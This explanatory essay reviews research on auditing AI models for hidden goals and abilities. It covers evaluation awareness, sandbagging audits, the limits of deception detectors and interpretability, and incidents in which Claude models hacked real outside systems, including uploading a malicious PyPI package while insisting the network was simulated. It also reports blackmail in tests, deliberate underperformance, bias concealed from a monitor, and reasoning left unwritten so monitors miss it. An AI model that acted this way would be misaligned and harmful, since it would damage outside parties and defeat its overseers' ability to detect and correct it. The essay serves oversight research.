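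To measure this more systematically, the researchers read descriptions of 50 random words or word fragments from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, gives the rate as 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

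False alarms could easily have distorted these figures. If each of the 50 descriptions had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the method would flag about 40% of ordinary conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rate on real traffic shows that such errors are much rarer than that. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In those two, the model may have been representing the topic of evaluation without representing itself as being evaluated.

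Two further checks make that explanation less likely for the tests themselves. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested increased the number of flags, and steering it away from that idea reduced the number. Rewriting the test prompts to sound more like real requests also tended to reduce it. But the flag rates don't measure levels of belief. On the blackmail test, the model openly wrote about being tested in more transcripts than the NLA method flagged. The method missed some of these because 50 samples from a long answer can easily miss the relevant passage.

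### What did Claude take to be real?

The reverse problem arose in four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated.

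Anthropic accepted this explanation in July 2026 but withdrew it that September in a fuller assessment, which combined tests of behaviour with readings of the model's internals. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The behavioural tests cast doubt on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model decided on the upload, adding signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. It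 stopped uploading the package by that route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. One tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. When Mythos 5 was describing its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated. That figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for an exercise that really was simulated. One description, for example, mentioned a real checkout page from the payments company Stripe, which might mean only that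 the page looked convincing.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about whether its actions were harmful. In 2,430 answers, the model described its environment as simulated and its actions as harmless, and in 4% of these the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text.

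Anthropic's researchers still trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because they have the most experience with them. But written reasoning can mislead both monitors and people. One of the company's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

A different belief mattered in another of the incidents, where Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference, while a banner forbidding access cut the rate at which the model acted against it from 69% to 23%. An auditor who had found only the belief that the target was real would have predicted the model's behaviour incorrectly.

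Anthropic found no sign in these incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task, so there may have been no hidden objective to find. Something similar happened in a separate incident at AISI, where agents had deliberately been given internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the incident on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data transfers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 attempts to hack outsiders, some involving fake online identities, and says AISI's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

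### Comparing the audits

Only the audits of deliberately trained models have a known right answer, so only they have a success rate to compare.

| Audit | What the model hid | How it learned to | What the auditors could use | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Ability, in two of five models | Imitating a weaker model | Transcripts, prompts, probes | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
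| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same | The same | Training as well | 2 of 5 |
| Marks and colleagues | The aim of exploiting reward models | Made-up documents, then practice | Several tools, including training data | 3 of 4 teams |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The same | The same | Conversation and an NLA | Agents could find it |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 tendencies | Documents or example conversations | Conversation and one added tool | 22–58% of runs, depending on the tool |

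The games differed in too many other ways to conclude that hidden objectives are easier to find than hidden abilities, even though the table seems to favour objectives. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had to identify the honest models as well as the sandbagging ones, and the red team had given some of the honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious. In the other games, every model under investigation had something to find. An auditor who assumed that every model was hiding something would have been right every time in those games but wrong about three models out of five in the sandbagging game.

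The clues differed too. A text search could find the documents that taught the model its objective, because they named the objective's subject. Cedar's training examples only showed a weaker model's answers, so they didn't have to mention sandbagging. The sandbagging team also had a remedy in demonstrations, since just one can restore a suppressed ability even if nobody understands how the model suppressed it. Auditors looking for a hidden objective had no equivalent, because no single right answer would bring out an unknown aim.

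### Does the model represent the fact about itself?

Another explanation for the results is that detection depends less on whether a secret concerns a goal or an ability than on whether the model represents the secret as a fact about itself. A deception probe can detect sandbagging only if the model's activations mark its answers as dishonest. An NLA can reveal that a model exploits reward models only if the model connects its behaviour with exploiting them. The model that Marks and colleagues trained had read about the biases before it learned to act on them, whereas Cedar and Oak were given only mistakes to imitate.

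AuditBench offers the best comparison, because its models were trained to show the same 14 behaviours in two ways, from descriptions of the behaviour or from examples of it. The models trained on descriptions were easier to audit and confessed more readily. The sandbagging study provides a smaller piece of evidence. In a practice round, the red team made one sandbagging model by training it on the outputs of a model that had been told to underperform. The trained model sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably had a clearer representation of itself as sandbagging. Probes and attempts to make it incriminate itself worked better than they did on Cedar and Oak.

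A simpler explanation for the AuditBench result is that a model trained on documents about its behaviour may just write more of them. The most successful tool on the document-trained models had them continue plain text, and it found the hidden behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those with the milder training against confession. Such a model would be easy to audit because it remembers the text, whether or not it connects the text with what it is doing at the moment.

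Cedar also fits the hypothesis poorly, because the deception probes responded to it even though it learned by imitation, with no descriptions of sandbagging. Perhaps it came to represent its answers as false without anyone teaching it to, since it originally knew the right ones. Or the probes may have been responding to something else, as they did with the double negatives.

A fairer test would teach the same hidden ability to two models, one through imitation and the other through documents that describe the model as sandbagging, and do the same with a hidden goal. If self-representation makes secrets easier to find, the same tools should find both the ability and the goal more easily in the document-trained models, even when auditors can't use text completion. None of these audits included a hidden ability taught through documents. Taylor and colleagues propose building such models, though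 they warn that a real sandbagger might never represent itself as one.

Even a clear sign that a model is sandbagging wouldn't show how much ability it is hiding. In Cedar, a sparse-autoencoder feature for possibly giving incorrect information was more active on tests than in ordinary chat, but its strength was only weakly related to how far Cedar was underperforming. Cedar's gains from training on one demonstration were much more closely related to its underperformance.

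## What can internal evidence establish without behaviour?

Training on one demonstration also showed that Cedar had a hidden ability, because Cedar then began solving problems it had been failing. Auditors have no comparable way to establish whether a model has a hidden goal.

A model has an ability if it succeeds under some suitable conditions, so an evaluator can confirm the ability by finding those conditions. Suppose a researcher's readings of a model's internals suggest that it can solve a certain kind of chemistry problem. She gives it ten new problems with four options each, and it gets them all right. Random guessing would do that about once in a million attempts (0.25¹⁰). She still has to rule out memorised answers, and if she trained the model first, she has to check that the training didn't teach the skill. There are known controls for both problems. Some abilities, such as building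 a weapon, are too dangerous to test directly, so she needs a safer stand-in task for those.

A claim about a goal covers many circumstances, and a single action can't confirm it because other goals would have led to the same action. Even a complete record of the model's actions would not settle which goal it has.

### One policy, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They assume, unrealistically, that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in every possible situation, so watching the agent for longer would teach the observer nothing.

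They divide the agent into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p, which contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

The trouble is that too many pairs do. Suppose a coding assistant finds a bug in its own work, which it can report or hide, and it reports the bug. At least three kinds of agent would do that:

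| Agent | Score for reporting | Score for hiding | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to report and chooses well | 0.8 | −0.5 | Takes the highest score |
| Wants to hide and always chooses badly | −0.8 | 0.5 | Takes the lowest score |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Reports whatever the scores are |

Reversing both parts of the first agent gives the second. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so:

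(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative therefore act identically in every situation. The third agent's planner ignores the scores, so it would produce the same policy with any reward function, and the policy by itself rules out no goal.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both parts adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate the first two agents. It doesn't count against the third either. Any pair that fits determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own, and the program for "do π whatever the scores" is barely longer than the policy's.

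A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include the size of every bias. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which any chosen pair was short.

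They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which behaviour can't supply. People share many such assumptions. If a man runs along a platform and misses his train, we assume he wanted to catch it. Evaluators rely on the same kind of assumption when they block an agent's usual route to an outcome. An agent that phones Northgate when the website is down seems to want to buy from Northgate, provided it is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

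If two agents act alike in every situation, it makes no difference which of them a company deploys, but no evaluator has seen an agent's whole policy. If she has tested 20 situations out of 30, each with two possible actions, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete policies fit her results, and each of them is the best policy for some goal. Developers also keep training their models, and if further training taught the second agent to choose well without changing its scores, it would start hiding bugs.

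None of this affects the question of whether the assistant is able to report a bug, because all three agents do it.

### What a look inside would add

The observer in this problem has what *Learning human preferences* calls black-box knowledge of the agent, a full map from inputs to outputs. An interpretability researcher can also examine the steps in between. If she finds a score for each action, and changing the scores changes the agent's choice, she has ruled out the hypothesis that the agent has no goals.

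A researcher who can read an assistant's internal scores for its options can also learn from a single situation how close the choice was. An assistant that scores reporting a bug at 0.8 and hiding it at −0.5 reports the bug, and so does one with scores of 0.10 and 0.09, but a slight change in circumstances might lead the second one to hide it. Someone who saw only the choices would have to find that change by trial and error.

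It is harder to distinguish the agent that wants to report from the one that wants to hide but chooses badly. Suppose she finds −0.8 for reporting, 0.5 for hiding and a step that picks the action with the lowest number. Route-finding software also picks the lowest number, and is right to do so because its numbers are journey times. The assistant's numbers might also measure something to be minimised. To find out, she would have to check how else the assistant uses them, such as whether it learns to repeat actions with low numbers or to avoid them.

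She also needs to know what the scores measure. Reporting a bug might score highly because it is honest or because users usually praise it. She could test this by giving the assistant a user who hates hearing about bugs and reading the scores again. She wouldn't have to wait for the assistant to do something harmful, but she would have to vary the circumstances, as in a behavioural test. This also assumes that the assistant contains distinct scores. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards don't guarantee that, because they are a way of describing an agent and needn't match any parts inside it.

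### Examples that nobody can label

The same problem comes up when researchers try to test a deception detector. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such a test needs transcripts that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something, so whether a transcript qualifies depends on what the model believes and wants.

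A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Much misleading behaviour involves no such expectation. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything, and a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden.

It is often unclear whether a model is planning or acting on a learned reflex. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about those applicants.

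Role-play is another source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or AI engineer. MASK would mark the reply to the president as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

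A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. But telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK characters. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was mistaken rather than lying.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test set has 200 transcripts marked deceptive, of which 140 are role-play and 60 are strategic deception, the dangerous kind. A probe that flags all the role-play and nothing else would catch 70% of the marked transcripts, while a perfect detector of strategic deception would catch only 30%.

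According to Smith and colleagues, we can usually infer one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions if we know the other two. For example, a biologist who knows that an animal is hungry can infer where it believes food is from where it goes. Researchers often know neither a language model's beliefs nor its desires, so they are trying to infer both from its actions alone, like an observer who knows only an agent's policy.

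### The limits of model organisms

Researchers might hope to avoid this problem by testing detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Because the researchers chose the flaw, they seem to know what a detector should find. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about this approach at first but became less so.

Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so a model that researchers have trained to lie may have learned only the behaviour, without the beliefs that would normally lie behind it. Training on made-up documents, the method used for several of the audited models, is meant to change beliefs. But Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and others in which this method didn't always implant the belief, and failed more often when the belief was implausible. Researchers therefore have to check whether the model holds the belief, using the same methods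 they would use on any other model.

Once researchers have trained a model to deny a belief, they can't confirm the belief by asking about it. Smith and colleagues see promise in beliefs that affect more than the model's statements. In one study, models that believed the user was of a particular gender acted on that belief but avoided stating it. The five reward-model biases that Marks and colleagues left out when training their model to act on such biases could serve the same purpose.

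Researchers can verify a hidden ability more reliably than a goal. Greenblatt and colleagues could type the password into a locked model and count how many problems it solved. But this didn't show whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which is a question about its goals.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a detector trained on simple cases works on strategic deception, though they don't say that such detectors will fail. A company would want to know whether a detector works before pausing a release because of its alarm. The same problem applies to methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as asking a model whether it has just lied. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

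### Listing every mechanism

The claims so far have been that something is present in a model. Evaluators also want to know that a model lacks something, such as a plan to escape or the ability to design a pathogen. Behaviour is weak evidence that either a goal or a capability is absent.

Sharkey and colleagues describe an ambitious alternative known as enumerative safety. Researchers would list every mechanism in a network, work out what each one does and confirm that none is dangerous. If the list were complete, they wouldn't have to guess which prompt would reveal dangerous behaviour.

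The list of mechanisms would have to be nearly perfect, since the network with a hidden ability differed from the one without it by a single weight. To establish abilities, it would also have to cover combinations of mechanisms. A model might have one mechanism for recalling chemistry, another for planning and another for checking its work, each harmless alone. A list of 1,000 mechanisms has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a long task may use far more than three at once. Reliability also matters, because a small difference in error rate can determine whether a model completes a hundred steps. The list also wouldn't include tools that someone later connects to the model.

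To rule out a goal, a list of mechanisms would have to cover fewer combinations if each goal had its own mechanism, but there is little reason to assume that each does. A fixed goal may be built into the weights that turn a situation into a plan, just as the chess program brings its queen out early though no part of it represents that tendency. The list would also have to include machinery that produces a new goal only in unusual circumstances. Even if the list were complete, researchers would still have to label the mechanisms as innocent or alarming, and a mechanism for planning ten steps ahead could be either, depending on what the plans are for.

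Researchers could remove the unexplained remainder by building a second model from only the parts they understood and using that one instead. But the parts that today's tools extract contain exact numerical values, which may carry information that the researchers' labels leave out, so the second model could still have behaviour that nobody had noticed.

Current tools are far from this standard, since natural language autoencoders and attribution graphs both leave much of a model unexplained. Two leading research groups have also turned to other work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks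 fully by breaking them into components. These decisions make a complete list less likely to arrive soon, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can produce whatever answers its overseers want, but faking its internal processing would presumably be much harder, so overseers should examine its internals.

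In 2025 Nanda argued that this holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers' tools miss things, and there is no ground truth for measuring how much. Models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of messy special-case rules. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Above all, he doesn't see how anyone could show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, or how much of the model they would have to understand first, whether 90% or 99.99%. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to rule misalignment out.

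He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current method will reach that level for a system far more intelligent than people. He holds this view tentatively, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that nobody has thought of.

He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a probe misses 20% of deceptive actions and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same actions, adding the probe catches nothing more. A mediocre probe can therefore be useful if it misses different actions than the monitor does. Since probes take little compute to run, they can also be used to select which actions get a more compute-intensive check.

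Nanda's argument applies most strongly to claims that a model lacks something, and those are just as hard to establish for abilities as for goals. It is a much weaker objection to evaluators using a reading of the model's internals to decide where to look next.

### Evidence that would convince other people

Even when researchers have a correct reading of a model's internals and good reason to trust it, they may still have to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to do this. One of its hypothetical examples is a tool that predicts that an action will have terrible consequences, for reasons that people can't follow even after an explanation. Another is a deception probe that becomes more active whenever the model gets a fake chance to escape.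 Decision-makers probably wouldn't take drastic and expensive steps on either basis, even if the method had strong support. They would want to see the model do something recognisably bad.

This is a prediction about people, and it could change. If one kind of reading of a model's internals had correctly predicted bad conduct many times, a company might act on the next such reading without waiting for the conduct itself. Redwood Research allows for that, because the earlier correct predictions would give the reading behavioural support.

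It also describes several uses for readings that persuade nobody outside a laboratory. Engineers who believe such a reading can tighten their precautions. Researchers can use a robust detector to test whether a new training method removes misalignment. A company could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act if a detector gave a certain result. A reading can also help researchers find behaviour that everybody can understand.

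The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes Anthropic's Jacobian Lens, which finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to words the model isn't writing. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens detected "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers disabled those patterns, Claude attempted blackmail in some runs. The lens readings had suggested that Claude behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and the blackmail confirmed this in a way that people can understand without knowing about activations.

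A strong enough intervention might make any model look misaligned, a risk Redwood Research also points out. Researchers therefore need to show that their intervention wasn't too strong. In the blackmail test, they would have to disable other patterns of similar size and check that Claude behaved normally.

A company would have less trouble convincing others that a model had a hidden ability than a hidden goal, because sceptics who distrusted the probe could watch the model do the task.

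### When models stop writing down their reasoning

The arguments for starting from behaviour depend on behaviour staying informative. Much of what evaluators now learn comes from the reasoning that models write before they act, and Lindsey says Anthropic has new priorities partly because that evidence is declining. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read only text will miss more, and Lindsey wants better tools for monitoring activations directly.

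Another reason is the need to investigate incidents such as the break-ins by Claude models, where everybody could see what the models had done but not why. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence can help people choose between explanations of a known act, but doubts that it could be the main evidence.

Lindsey makes a strong case that internal readings are needed, but this doesn't show that they are accurate. Checking their accuracy requires labelled examples, and written reasoning is one of the best sources of these, because a model that writes out a plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt about its intent. In 2025, Smith and colleagues observed that the most sophisticated known cases of deception all involved written reasoning of this kind. They warned that a detector based only on such cases might be detecting talk of deception and miss a model that deceived without writing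 about it. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have a greater need for internal readings but fewer clear cases to check them against.

It is easier to confirm that a model can solve problems without written reasoning than that it has an aim it doesn't write down. Anthropic could establish that Mythos 5.2 has this ability by having it answer without writing out its reasoning and counting the correct answers. Researchers can look for signs of an unwritten aim in the model's activations, but to test their interpretation they need situations in which that aim and other possible aims would lead to different actions.
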